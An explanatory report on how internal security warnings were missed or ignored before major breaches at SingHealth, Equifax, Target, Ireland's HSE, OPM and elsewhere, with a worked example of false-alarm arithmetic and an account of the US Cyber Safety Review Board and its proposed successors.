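# Ignored internal warnings in major cyber breaches, and what they teach AI safety and security teams

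## What breach investigations are and how a warning is meant to travel

In 2018 attackers copied the personal details of about 1.5 million patients from the database of SingHealth, a group of public hospitals and clinics in Singapore. Some of the IT administrators noticed suspicious activity and followed it up on their own initiative, but colleagues who had key roles in reporting and responding to security incidents failed to act in time, even when there were clear signs that an attack was in progress. A committee of inquiry reached these findings after five months, and a minister summarised them for parliament in *Government's response to the report of the COI* (2019), published by Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI. The committee concluded that better preparation could have limited or even stopped the theft.

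Investigators of other large breaches have often found something similar. A breach occurs when someone gains access to an organisation's systems or data without permission. A post-mortem is a written investigation, after an incident, of what happened and why. An internal technical warning is a signal of a weakness or an attack that came from an organisation's own tools, staff or auditors before the main harm was done. Tips from customers and outside researchers do not count. A warning counts even if it was hard to pick out at the time. Investigators can misjudge how hard it was because of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more predictable once it is known.

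### Alerts, findings and concerns

Internal technical warnings come in three kinds. An alert is a monitoring tool's report of suspicious activity, such as someone reading a mailbox from an unfamiliar program. Alerts arrive in large numbers, and many are false. A finding is a weakness recorded by an audit, scan or penetration test (an authorised trial attack). The weakness, such as an unpatched server, may last for months without anyone exploiting it. A concern is an engineer's judgement that a design or decision is dangerous. It may exist only as a remark in a meeting or a paragraph in an email.

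Every warning should pass through the same stages. A person or a tool raises it. Someone then performs triage, the first sorting of alerts or reports into those to pursue and those to close. A warning worth pursuing goes to an owner, the person who answers for the system at risk and can order work on it. The owner decides what to do, engineers or administrators make the fix, and someone who didn't make the fix checks that it works. If the owner lacks the authority to decide, they escalate the warning, which means passing it to someone with more authority. In most large organisations, that is the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for security, and above the CISO, the chief executive and the board of directors.

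A repair can cost more than the likely damage, or break something that customers rely on. An organisation may then choose risk acceptance, a recorded decision by a named person to leave a known weakness unfixed. The name and the record distinguish a choice from neglect. If an activity might need to stop while a problem is open, decision rights are the rules on who may pause, stop or restart it. MDDI reported that the SingHealth committee thought decisions about trade-offs between security, operations and cost should go to the board and chief executive, not only to the CISO and technical staff.

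### Following a warning from stage to stage

The people who handle an alert at its first stages work in a security operations centre, the team that watches alerts and starts the response to an attack. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the work of a US government panel that examined major incidents, describes an alert at the US State Department that took nearly the intended route. The department's analysts had written their own rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to search a log of access to Microsoft mailboxes. The centre detected anomalies on 15 June 2023, and the rule produced several alerts on Friday 16 June. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had given false alarms before, but the analysts investigated, classed the event as moderate, and contacted Microsoft the same day.

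Microsoft owned the system, so the warning now had to pass through a second organisation. Microsoft's staff first assumed that the intruders had used stolen passwords or infected devices. On 26 June they discovered that the intruders, a group linked to China, were forging login tokens with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Microsoft then escalated the case to its highest level of urgency. The group reached the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, had access to some of them for at least six weeks, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. So even an alert that analysts handled well did not prevent serious harm. State could read the log behind the alert only because it paid for a premium licence, and a customer on a cheaper plan would not have had that log.

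A finding moves more slowly. An auditor or scanning team records the weakness, a security manager rates its severity, and the system's owner receives it with a repair date. The auditor or tester should then return and test the weakness again. This last step is easy to leave out, and the SingHealth committee specifically asked for regular vulnerability searches followed by audits to confirm that somebody had closed the gaps. Planned repairs can also slip. In the Microsoft case, the Cyber Safety Review Board reported that the company had meant to retire the signing key in March 2021 but delayed its removal because of difficulties in strengthening the surrounding systems; the key still worked two years later.

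Someone also needs to be responsible for findings in practice as well as on the organisation chart. SingHealth was responsible for its patients' data but relied entirely on a separate company, Integrated Health Information Systems, to run its technology, and its managers had no clear view of the security risks. Equifax, the American credit-reporting company that lost the data of 148 million people in 2017, had the same problem within a single firm. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), Equifax had no clear lines of authority in its IT management, which created a gap between writing security policy and carrying it out.

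An engineer's concern has the least settled route. No tool gives it a number or a severity, and the engineer's manager, who is usually the first to assess it, may also be responsible for the product or deadline it threatens. If the manager agrees, the concern can become a finding with an owner and a date. If not, the engineer has to find someone else with authority, such as the CISO, an internal auditor or a board member. Organisations have good reason to keep that route open because, as the SingHealth committee observed, junior staff are often the first to notice an incident.

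### Who investigates, and what they can compel

How much the public learns about a missed warning depends heavily on who investigates and what they can demand. Committees of the US Congress can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify. Garvey (2021), in testimony for the Congressional Research Service, explained that a recipient must comply unless a valid privilege or other legal justification applies, but that a subpoena is only as effective as its enforcement. Congress has no quick way to enforce one on its own, so it usually has to ask the Justice Department to prosecute or a court to order compliance. During the House committee's 14-month Equifax inquiry, staff reviewed more than 122,000 pages of documents and conducted transcribed interviews with three former employees. The resulting report is an official document, but only the committee's Republican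 members released it.

Commissions and committees of inquiry, common in countries with a British legal tradition, have stronger powers. Jayakumar (2007), then Singapore's deputy prime minister, described the powers in the country's rewritten inquiry law in *Second reading speech on Inquiries Bill by DPM Prof S Jayakumar*. An inquiry can summon witnesses, examine them on oath, and issue arrest warrants for those who stay away. Anyone who gives false evidence or destroys documents risks up to seven years in prison. The inquiry cannot rule on civil or criminal liability, and Jayakumar argued that this limit would make witnesses less reluctant to speak. It can still find, as fact, that someone's carelessness caused an outcome.

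The SingHealth committee worked under these rules. Its chair was Richard Magnus, a retired senior district judge, and its other members came from a cybersecurity company, a healthcare management company and the national trade union body, according to MDDI's *Public Report of the COI into the cyber attack* (2019). The committee heard 37 witnesses over 22 days, mostly in public, and produced a classified report and a public one.

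Regulators can punish as well as investigate. Singapore's privacy regulator ran its own inquiry into the same breach and fined Integrated Health Information Systems S$750,000 and SingHealth S$250,000, its highest penalties until then. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside US federal agencies, have a right to their own agency's records and can subpoena documents from outsiders, though most cannot force a private citizen to testify. A firm hired by the victim, as Equifax hired the forensic company Mandiant, cannot compel anyone to provide evidence. Its access comes from a contract, and the client normally decides how much of the findings to publish. Journalists cannot compel evidence either and depend on sources, leaks and public records, but they sometimes publish before official investigators do. Politico reported the story of the State Department's alert in September 2023, six months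 before the official review, which cited its report.

These differences affect how much weight an account deserves. An inquiry that took sworn evidence and read the internal documents can establish who received a warning and when. A former employee's allegation may be just as accurate, but it remains one person's account until documents or testimony support it. A company's admission of a failure is usually strong evidence because it is against the company's interest, but its explanation of the cause deserves more caution. In September 2023 Microsoft published a post saying it had determined the likely root cause of the Exchange intrusion. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board in November that the post was inaccurate, but corrected it only on 12 March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly.

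### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Most of these investigators start work after a particular disaster and move on when it is over. The Cyber Safety Review Board was meant to be more permanent. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and its first members joined in February 2022. It was loosely modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. Members came from federal agencies and the private sector, and they had to withdraw from any review in which they had a conflict of interest.

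The Board had little formal power. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), a set of answers from the federal cyber defence agency that supported the Board, describes an advisory body with no regulatory authority or subpoena power. It relied on voluntary cooperation, and only the president, the secretary of homeland security or the director of CISA could assign it a case.

The Board completed three reviews. The first covered a flaw in the widely used software Log4j, and the second covered the extortion group Lapsus$. The third, on the Exchange intrusion, had the most visible effect. The Board judged that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then told all staff to put security ahead of other priorities. Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, took this as proof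 that a young body without legal force could move one of the world's largest companies. Greene led the team that drafted the Board's founding order and later sat on the Board, so he is not a neutral judge, but he also criticized it. He thought the Board should not have reviewed Lapsus$, because the group was already well known and the government had no special insight to add. He also wanted the Board to have a limited power to compel cooperation, since the next company might be less forthcoming than Microsoft.

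Greene called the Board's closeness to CISA perhaps the biggest mistake in its design. In late 2024 the Board was starting its fourth review, which covered a Chinese operation against American telecommunications companies, known in the industry as Salt Typhoon. CISA was helping the victims at the same time, and some feared that whatever they told its responders would reach the Board. An investigator can therefore discourage victims from reporting what responders need to act quickly.

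The Board never finished the review. In January 2025 the new Trump administration ended the membership of every advisory board at the Department of Homeland Security, including one on AI safety and security, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). The reason given in the memo was a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", as SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* reported. The order that created the Board was still in force when Greene wrote in September 2025, so the Board still existed legally but had no members.

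### What exists now

The Board's seats were still empty in November 2026, when Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency all suffered outages within six days. Officials did not attribute any of the outages to hackers. Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, found that the institutions had largely investigated themselves and that no federal agency had published an account covering all the failures. The old Board might not have published one either, since none of its reviews concerned an accidental outage. Not everyone wanted the Board back unchanged. In 2025, Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, complained that it lacked a mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest.

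Two proposals for a successor are before Congress. Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced the first, the ROOT CAUSE Act, on 17 November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). It would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA, the location Greene had advised against. In September, Senator Ed Markey proposed an independent board with subpoena power. Both proposals will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

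Australia has gone further, appointing a seven-member Cyber Incident Review Board in May 2026 under Narelle Devine, the global CISO of the telecoms company Telstra. The Department of Home Affairs' *The Cyber Incident Review Board* describes "no-fault" reviews that begin only after the incident response ends, which should ease the conflict that affected the Salt Typhoon review. The affected organisation, the minister, the national cyber coordinator or a board member can refer an incident. Under the Australian Government's *Cyber Security Act 2024*, the chair can first request documents and then require certain entities to produce them, with a civil penalty for refusal. The European Union has given its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, a similar task of reviewing major cross-border attacks, but ENISA had not yet conducted such a review when The Record's *Australia launches cyber review board modeled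 on version disbanded in US* was published.

### Three cases and where the warning failed

The table's counts of people affected reflect different kinds of harm. Equifax and SingHealth lost personal records in bulk, while the Exchange intruders read the email of a few hundred selected people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China.

| Breach | Year | People affected | Main investigator | Stage at which the warning failed |
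|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax | 2017 | 148 million | House Oversight Committee | Fixing: observable weaknesses stayed open |
| SingHealth | 2018 | About 1.5 million | Committee of inquiry | Escalation: staff in key reporting roles did not act in time |
| Microsoft Exchange Online | 2023 | More than 500, at 22 organisations | Cyber Safety Review Board | Raising: Microsoft did not detect the theft of its key and learned of the intrusion from a customer |

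Tracing a breach to a single stage is a simplification, because a failure late in one warning's route can prevent the next warning from starting. Equifax let more than 300 security certificates expire, 79 of them for monitoring critical parts of its business. One stayed expired for 19 months, so the company could not see the attackers taking data out of its network.

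## Alerts that were seen but not passed on

Unlike Equifax's staff, the people who ran SingHealth's systems could see signs of the attack. Administrators noticed failed logins 16 days before the theft of patient records began, and some staff reported what they saw to their managers. Senior management did not hear about the attack until 9 July 2018, five days after the theft ended.

### SingHealth, day by day

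The attackers had been inside the network for months by then. According to the committee of inquiry's executive summary, reproduced in *Singapore Population-scale Data Breach* (2019), they got in around 23 August 2017, most likely through phishing (messages that trick people into opening harmful files or links). From December they moved from machine to machine and took over administrators' accounts. They wanted the database of electronic medical records, which staff reached through intermediate machines called Citrix servers. Integrated Health Information Systems (IHiS), which ran SingHealth's technology, was also responsible for reporting security incidents.

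An early sign came in January 2018, when machines in the network repeatedly contacted foreign internet addresses. The manager in charge of incident response ignored it, according to Ee's *Prevention Is No Cure*, a case study based on the committee's full report.

On 11 June, IHiS administrators noticed unauthorised logins to the Citrix servers and failed attempts to enter the records database. They saw similar activity on 12 and 13 June. One database administrator assumed that the failed logins she noticed were her colleagues testing the system, but others were more suspicious. In *Probe report on SingHealth data breach points to basic failings*, Tham (2019) named the system engineer Benjamin Lee among several junior staff who showed initiative in spotting and reporting the activity, although none of them realised that a sophisticated attack was under way.

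What they saw reached two middle managers. The security incident response manager led the team meant to deal with attacks. The information security officer for SingHealth's group of hospitals was responsible for deciding whether upper management needed to know. The security officer learned of the activity in June but did not understand its significance, took no steps to find out more, and in effect left the decision to the incident manager. The incident manager never activated the full response team, which left the work to a three-person emergency unit with only one member formally trained in incident response. The unit reformatted infected workstations instead of isolating them, erasing possible evidence.

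Staff noticed malicious activity again on 26 June, but they did not know that the attackers had obtained a working login for the records database that day. The attackers began copying records from the database on 27 June, and nobody at IHiS noticed for a week.

On Wednesday 4 July, an administrator of the records system noticed strange queries running on the database. The administrator and colleagues stopped them and blocked further attempts, and the attackers never made another successful query. By then it was clear that someone might have breached a critical system, yet the security officer still showed what the committee called "an alarming lack of concern".

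On Friday 6 July, Lee urged his colleagues in a group chat to report the incident to higher authorities. The incident manager replied that once the matter reached management, there would be a lot of pressure and work, according to wiki.sg's *SingHealth data breach (2018)*, which cites evidence from a hearing that October. IHiS's senior managers learned of the attack on the night of Monday 9 July. SingHealth's leaders, the health ministry and the Cyber Security Agency, the national body that helps to deal with serious attacks, learned of it the next day. The agency's investigators started work that night.

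The Singapore Ministry of Health's public announcement on 20 July, *SingHealth's IT System Target of Cyberattack*, dated the detection to 4 July and said that administrators had acted immediately. The inquiry found that the first detection came more than three weeks before 4 July.

There were two delays, with different consequences. If someone had escalated the failed logins between 11 and 26 June, responders could have cut the attackers off before they took anything. Escalation on 4 July would have been too late to save the records, but it could have brought expert help sooner against intruders who still had footholds in the network and became active again on 19 July. Lee's exchange with the incident manager belongs to this later delay. But according to Ee, the manager also told his staff in June to hold off reporting because of the work it would create, so the same attitude probably affected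 the earlier delay, which mattered more.

### Why the incident manager wanted proof first

The incident manager and the security officer both misunderstood what counted as a "security incident" and when they had to report one. IHiS put great weight on "confirming" an incident before reporting it. Under that approach, technical staff would look into failed logins, and management would hear only about a proven breach.

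He also had personal reasons to wait. He said that his team would have "no day, no night" if he reported the attack. One middle manager's supervisor suggested that declaring an incident that proved to be a false alarm would "look bad on the person who made the declaration". The committee found that the manager delayed because he expected extra pressure, but said only that the evidence "suggests" he feared looking foolish.

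The manager was also unlikely to get the confirmation he wanted without the outside help he was putting off. IHiS's emergency unit lacked the training and tools to confirm an attack of this kind, whereas the Cyber Security Agency quickly established the extent of the breach once it was called in. The group chief information officer told the inquiry that a quick report has value even when the evidence is inconclusive, and the committee later recommended that any attempt to compromise a system should count as a reportable incident.

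Two of the committee's five key findings concern escalation. The first is that IHiS staff lacked the awareness, training and resources to understand what they were seeing. The administrators did not know that they needed to escalate the matter to the Cyber Security Agency, and they had no framework for reporting incidents. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that staff at the hearings also described having little or no training in how to report. The second finding is that people in key response roles failed to act in time. The fifth, that the theft was not inevitable, also rests partly on the missed signs, as the committee described the attacker as "stealthy but not silent". The other two findings cover technical weaknesses and the attackers' skill.

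IHiS dismissed the incident manager and the leader of the Citrix team, demoted the security officer, and fined its chief executive and four other senior managers. Singapore's Ministry of Health, in its *Ministerial Statement on the Committee of Inquiry into the Cyber-Attack* (2019), blamed the incident manager's "passiveness even after repeated alerts by his staff". IHiS also sent letters of commendation to three employees who had persisted.

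The committee condemned "a blanket of middle-management mistakes" but also found deeper problems in the organisation's culture, and *SingHealth Cyber Attack* (2019), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, described a culture of complacency. The supervisor's remark about false alarms also suggests that the problem went beyond one manager. A more conscientious manager would still have had a boss who thought a mistaken report looked bad, and administrators who had no set way to reach anyone else.

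### Target and Ireland's health service

The alert got further at the American retailer Target, where thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards in late 2013. *Missed Alarms and 40 Million Stolen Credit Card Numbers* (Riley, Elgin, Lawrence and colleagues, 2014) reconstructed the case for Bloomberg Businessweek, mainly from interviews with former employees and people who knew about the hack. Target had recently bought a FireEye tool to detect malicious software. A team in Bangalore watched its alerts around the clock and passed serious ones to the security operations centre in Minneapolis.

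On 30 November the thieves installed software to send the card data out of the network. The FireEye tool raised an alert, and Target's team in Bangalore told the team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. More alerts followed. Target's antivirus software had also detected suspicious behaviour on the same server. The company understood what was happening only after the US Justice Department contacted it on 12 December.

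The FireEye tool could have deleted the malicious software automatically, but Target's security team had switched that function off. This was not necessarily careless, since a security chief at another company told the reporters that teams usually want to make the final decision themselves. But with deletion off, removing the software depended on staff in Minneapolis responding to the alert.

The Wall Street Journal's *Target Warned of Vulnerabilities Before Data Breach* (2014) reported, from unnamed sources, that at least one Target analyst had asked for a more thorough security review of the payment system about two months before the attack, and that the company at first dismissed the request. Such a review might not have found the weakness the thieves used. The Senate Commerce Committee staff's 2014 study of the breach relied heavily on press accounts, so it adds less independent confirmation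 than its official status might suggest.

The evidence on Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) is firmer. Its board commissioned the accounting firm PwC to investigate a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt an organisation's data and demand payment to unlock it. PwC's report, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), traced the attack to a malicious spreadsheet that an employee opened on 18 March 2021. On 31 March the antivirus software on that computer detected two tools that ransomware groups often use. The HSE had set the software to monitor, not block, so the attackers carried on.

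The warnings became more frequent in May. One hospital found malicious activity on a central server on 10 May, and another told the HSE about suspicious alerts on 12 May. The next day the antivirus supplier emailed the HSE's security team about unhandled threats, some dating from 7 May, on at least 16 systems. The security team asked the server team to restart the servers. Early on 14 May the attackers set off the ransomware, and hospitals across the country went back to pen and paper.

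PwC concluded that the HSE had not opened a security investigation in response to any of these detections and had missed chances to stop the attack. PwC also found that no senior executive was responsible for cybersecurity. Two managers at SingHealth each had a duty to escalate and did not, whereas at the HSE it was hard to say whose duty it was. Restarting a server is a sensible response to an ordinary fault, and people whose job is to keep machines running will tend to respond to an alert in that way.

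### Homeland Security in 2026

In a more recent case, the US Department of Homeland Security twice dismissed suspicious activity on its Homeland Security Information Network as a false alarm before accepting that the intrusion was real, according to *DHS network intrusion was twice ruled a false positive before breach confirmed* (DiMolfetta, 2026) and *Hackers breached DHS after alarms were twice ruled 'false positives'* (Amir, 2026). The activity was first noticed in mid-to-late May 2026. Federal, state and local governments use the network to share intelligence and coordinate their response to emergencies, and that summer it was supporting security at the football World Cup.

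Hackers reportedly had access to the network's servers in late May and early June and may have seen sensitive but unclassified information, according to SC Media's *DHS investigating breach of intelligence sharing platform* (2026). If these dates are right, the first alarm came shortly before the hackers reached the servers or at about the same time. In early July it was still unclear how much they had taken or who they were.

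These are press reports, so they deserve less weight than the findings on SingHealth and the HSE. An official account may follow, because the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, is to examine the hack. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other incidents*, reported that the office was expected to criticise the department for telling Congress late. A second dismissal is not automatically worse than the first. A repeat of the same alarm should have changed the analysts' minds only if it brought new evidence or if they had guessed at a harmless explanation in May instead of finding a convincing one.

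### The arithmetic of false alarms

Most alerts are false, even when the tool that produces them is good, because attacks are rare. Suppose a network records 10,000 events a day, 2 of which are malicious, and that the monitoring tool flags 95% of malicious events and only 1% of harmless ones.

On an average day, the tool will flag 1.9 of the 2 malicious events (95%) and about 100 of the 9,998 harmless ones (1%). Analysts therefore receive about 102 alerts a day, of which about one in 54 is real.

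A second signal could come from a different source, such as a record of the same account logging in from an unfamiliar place. If it appears in 80% of malicious cases and 5% of harmless ones, it will accompany about 1.5 of the 1.9 real alerts and 5 of the 100 false ones. An alert with both signals would then be real about 23% of the time.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Share that is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
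| All events in a day | 2 | 9,998 | 0.02% |
| Events the tool flags | 1.9 | 100 | 1.9% |
| Flagged events with the second signal | 1.5 | 5 | 23% |

Making the tool more sensitive would barely help. Even if it caught every malicious event, the share of alerts that were real would rise only from 1.9% to about 2%. If it flagged one harmless event in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, the share would rise to 16%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) argued that the rate of false alarms limits a detection system's usefulness more than its ability to spot attacks does.

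An analyst who looked only at alerts with both signals would miss about a quarter of all malicious events, compared with 5% for someone who checked every alert, so it is safer to use the second signal to decide which alerts to check first. The calculation assumes that the two signals are independent, meaning that whatever causes a false alarm in one does not also cause one in the other. If two tools both react to the same routine maintenance job, the second signal adds much less than the table indicates.

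A second warning signal helps only if someone considers it alongside the first. Staff at SingHealth had seen unauthorised logins to the Citrix servers, failed logins to the database, and the same pattern on three days in a row. These signals were not fully independent, but together they were far stronger evidence than any one of them. The committee found that staff could not connect what they had noticed with the methods of an advanced attacker, and Ee found that they treated the events in isolation. Target similarly had two products pointing to the same server.

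False alarms are also a reason Target and the HSE might have wanted their tools to report threats without acting on them. In the example, a tool that automatically blocked everything it flagged would interrupt about 100 harmless activities a day, and in a hospital some of those interruptions could affect patients. But an organisation whose tools only report threats needs enough people to review the alerts. At 15 minutes each, 102 alerts a day would take more than 25 hours of work.

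### How analysts handle false alarms

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and then interviewed 21. The practitioners confirmed that their tools produced many false alarms, which they had to check by hand. In most cases, the tool had correctly detected the behaviour it was looking for, but the behaviour had a legitimate explanation. For example, an administrator scanning the network for faults can set off the same alarm as an intruder looking for a way in.

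An analyst who knows the organisation can close an alert about administrator activity in seconds, and usually correctly. But a skilled intruder uses administrators' accounts, as SingHealth's did, and so produces activity that experienced staff have learned to explain away. The database administrator who thought her colleagues were testing the system made a guess that would have been right on most days.

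Larger surveys suggest that the volume of alerts affects how people respond to them. Trend Micro (2021) polled 2,303 IT security decision-makers in 21 countries for *Security Operations on the Backfoot*. About half said their teams felt overwhelmed by alerts, and around four in ten admitted to sometimes switching alerts off or ignoring them. Trend Micro had a commercial interest in the result because it sells security products marketed as reducing this burden.

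Kokulu, Soneji, Bao and colleagues (2019), however, found in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* that false alarms troubled the 18 analysts and managers they interviewed less than is commonly thought. Poor visibility of the devices on their own networks concerned them more. Both interview studies were small. They show that false alarms are common and that analysts learn to discount them, but neither measured how often analysts wrongly dismiss a real attack, so they cannot show how many breaches result.

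### Was it reasonable to dismiss them?

Target defended its staff in similar terms. It said in 2014 that its systems logged a vast number of events each week, and that its team had evaluated the small amount of the thieves' activity that came to its attention and decided it did not need immediate follow-up. Target was admitting that staff saw the alerts, while claiming that they made a judgement call that only later turned out badly.

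The defence is partly convincing. In the worked example, an analyst who closed every alert without looking would be right 98% of the time. Nobody investigates the thousands of correct dismissals, so a post-mortem makes the one wrong dismissal look stranger than it was.

But an alert can be worth reporting even when it is probably false, because missing a real attack can do far more harm than reporting a false alarm. A report is worth making when the harm it could prevent, multiplied by the chance that the attack is real, is greater than the burden of making it. At a 1.9% chance, the harm would need to be about 54 times the burden, and at 23%, a little over four times. A few days of extra work for a response team is a small burden compared with a breach of 1.5 million people's medical records, so even quite weak evidence can justify a phone call. The same test does not justify pursuing all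 102 alerts with equal urgency, and an analyst with time for 20 of them has to leave most alone. The question then is whether managers provided enough staff, or tuned the tools well enough, for the job they had set.

The defence is most plausible for Target, where analysts had to pick out a few alerts from a very large number, although the Bangalore team had already done some of that sorting. It is weaker for the HSE, whose supplier had singled out 16 systems by the day before the attack. It is also weaker for Capita, a British outsourcing company that was slow to isolate an infected computer in 2023, because the security tool had marked the alert as high priority. For Homeland Security, whether the defence holds depends on what the analysts checked before dismissing the alarms.

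Alert overload explains the SingHealth case least well. The incident manager's own staff had already sorted through the alerts and were repeatedly telling him that something was wrong. The US State Department's analysts were also unsure of their alert in 2023, but they contacted Microsoft the same day. The incident manager mostly weighed the consequences of reporting for himself and his team, which were immediate and certain. The much greater harm from staying silent fell on patients, who did not know there was a decision to make.

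## Weaknesses that were recorded but not fixed

A manager who is told about a confirmed weakness has less room for doubt than the incident manager at SingHealth, who could say he was unsure whether an attack was happening. Equifax knew about the software flaw that thieves used against it in 2017. It had a free patch and had told staff to install it within 48 hours, but the flaw was still open when the attack began two months later.

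### Equifax before the breach

The House Oversight Committee reported on the case first, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations followed in March 2019 with a bipartisan staff report, *How Equifax Neglected Cybersecurity and Suffered a Devastating Data Breach*. Equifax said the House report contained significant inaccuracies, but the two reports agree on the main events.

Equifax had no separate written policy on patching (installing updates that fix known flaws) until 2015. Its internal auditors then checked whether staff were following the new policy and, according to the Senate report, found more than 8,500 known vulnerabilities still unpatched. More than 1,000 of these were on systems that outsiders could reach, and the auditors rated them as medium risk or worse.

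The auditors also explained the backlog. Staff were missing the deadlines in Equifax's own policy, and the company relied on what the auditors called an "honor system", in which nobody checked that patches had been installed. Equifax also had no complete inventory of its hardware and software. Without one, a security team that warns about a dangerous program cannot tell which machines run it or who maintains them.

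Equifax never carried out a follow-up audit, and several of the problems were still there in 2017. The company had been warned about problems with how it handled security warnings in general two years before it received the most important one.

### The notice of 9 March 2017

On 7 March 2017 the Apache Software Foundation disclosed a flaw in Struts, a free toolkit that many companies use to build websites. The flaw, which received the highest possible severity score, let an attacker run commands on the server by sending a specially written web request. The Department of Homeland Security alerted Equifax on 8 March. The next day, Equifax's threat and vulnerability team emailed more than 400 employees, telling anyone responsible for a system that used Struts to patch it within 48 hours.

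One such system was the portal where consumers disputed errors in their credit records. It had grown out of software from the 1970s. The developer who knew that the portal used Struts was not on the mailing list. The developer's manager was on it but, according to the Senate investigators, did not forward the message to anyone on the team. The Government Accountability Office found that the list was out of date, and SecureWorld reported that it left out the people responsible for patching the portal.

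The deadline passed on Saturday 11 March. Nobody had to reply to the email, so the portal team's silence looked the same as that of a team with no Struts to patch. The security team discussed the flaw at its monthly meetings in March and April and then dropped it from the agenda.

On 15 March, Equifax scanned its internet-facing systems for vulnerable copies of Struts and found none. The House committee found that the scanner had searched only the top-level directory of the portal's server, while Struts was in a folder further down. The security team could reasonably have taken the result as reassuring, but an accurate inventory would have exposed the mistake at once by listing the copy of Struts that the scan missed.

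On 14 March, the company also added a rule to its intrusion detection system to catch attempts to exploit the flaw. The rule could work only on traffic the system could read.

### The expired certificate

Most website traffic is encrypted. To inspect it, a company can install a device that decrypts the traffic, checks it and sends it on. The device needs a valid security certificate to do this, and the certificate for the device monitoring the dispute portal had expired. The device was set to let traffic through uninspected in that case, so the portal kept working and no customer or employee had reason to complain.

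Official accounts disagree about how long the certificate was expired, but they all indicate that the device already could not inspect encrypted traffic when the attack began. The House committee's figure of 19 months is the longest. The Senate subcommittee dated the expiry to November 2016, eight months before anyone replaced the certificate, and the Government Accountability Office said that it expired about ten months before the breach.

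Someone used the Struts flaw to run a command on the portal on 10 March, before the 48 hours were up, but investigators found no sign that the intruder took personal data then. The main attack began on 13 May and continued for 76 days. The attackers found a file of unencrypted usernames and passwords, which let them into 48 databases unrelated to the portal. They ran about 9,000 queries and found personal data 265 times.

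On the night of 29 July, staff installed dozens of new certificates, including the one for the portal. Once they could inspect the portal's traffic, they almost immediately noticed suspicious activity from an intrusion that had gone unseen for weeks. They took the portal offline the next day. According to the Government Accountability Office's account, quoted by SecureWorld, the administrator then recognised commands that were not part of normal operations.

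Several of Equifax's safeguards failed for overlapping reasons. The email depended on a correct list of recipients, and the scan depended on knowing where to search. Both would have worked better with the inventory that the auditors had found missing in 2015. The detection rule and the traffic monitor depended on the same neglected certificate.

### The manager who did not forward an email

On 2 October 2017 Equifax dismissed Graeme Payne, a senior vice-president whose responsibilities included the dispute portal. The company said he had failed to forward the email about Struts. The next day Richard Smith, who had retired as chief executive a week earlier, told a House subcommittee that the breach resulted from a human error and a technological one. He said the human error was that the person responsible for telling the organisation to apply the patch had not done so.

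Payne told the House committee that the idea of a senior vice-president passing every vulnerability alert to people three or four layers below him "just doesn't hold water". He added that the company had a problem if it had to rely on that.

Payne had an obvious interest in this argument, but the documents support much of it. The email went to more than 400 people and did not name him, or anyone else, as responsible for patching the portal. Equifax's patching policy defined roles for system and application owners, but the company had not made clear who filled those roles for the portal. Forwarding the email would have fixed only one of the failures. The scan would still have missed the flaw, the certificate would still have been out of date, and the next patch notice would have depended on another manager remembering to forward it.

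This does not excuse everyone who received the message. A manager who knows that a team runs old, internet-facing software should probably ask about a flaw with the maximum severity score. But Smith blamed one person's lapse for the failure of a process that had no reliable owner. The House committee attributed the breach to the company's wider failures and concluded that it had been entirely preventable.

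### The Office of Personnel Management

At Equifax the warning did not reach the person who could act on it, but leaders at the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, received the same kinds of findings year after year. In 2014 and 2015 hackers took background-investigation records on 21.5 million people, personnel files on 4.2 million and fingerprints from 5.6 million. The background records include debts, drug use and foreign contacts, which applicants for security clearances must disclose.

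The House Oversight and Government Reform Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) is the main public account. The committee's Republican staff wrote the 241-page report after a year-long investigation, and Krebs on Security (2016) called it perhaps the most exhaustive timeline of the breach. Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, rejected the report, partly because he thought it neglected the role of government contractors. That dispute does not affect the inspector general's audits, since most of them predate the discovery of the theft.

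OPM's inspector general had warned about weak information security since at least 2005, and from 2007 classed the agency's security management as a material weakness, an auditor's term for a serious failure of control. In November 2014 the inspector general's auditors reported that OPM had no comprehensive inventory of its servers, databases and network devices, the same gap that Equifax's auditors found a year later. None of OPM's 47 major applications required staff to log in with a government smart card, a requirement that would have made a stolen password much less useful.

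The inspector general's most drastic recommendation was that OPM's director consider shutting down every system without a valid security authorisation. Before a federal agency runs a system, it has to assess the system's security, and a senior official has to sign off on any remaining risk. At the time, agencies generally had to repeat this every three years. OPM had 21 systems due for renewal in 2014 and failed to finish 11 of them on time. More than 65% of the systems that OPM operated itself depended on two support systems among those 11.

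OPM refused to turn off the systems. In its written response, it promised to keep authorisations current without interrupting its work. The director, Katherine Archuleta, later told Congress that she had to consider everything the agency did, and that she had decided to keep the systems running while improving them. OPM pays federal pensions and at that time ran most of the government's background checks. Turning off the systems that most of its own software ran on would certainly have caused immediate harm.

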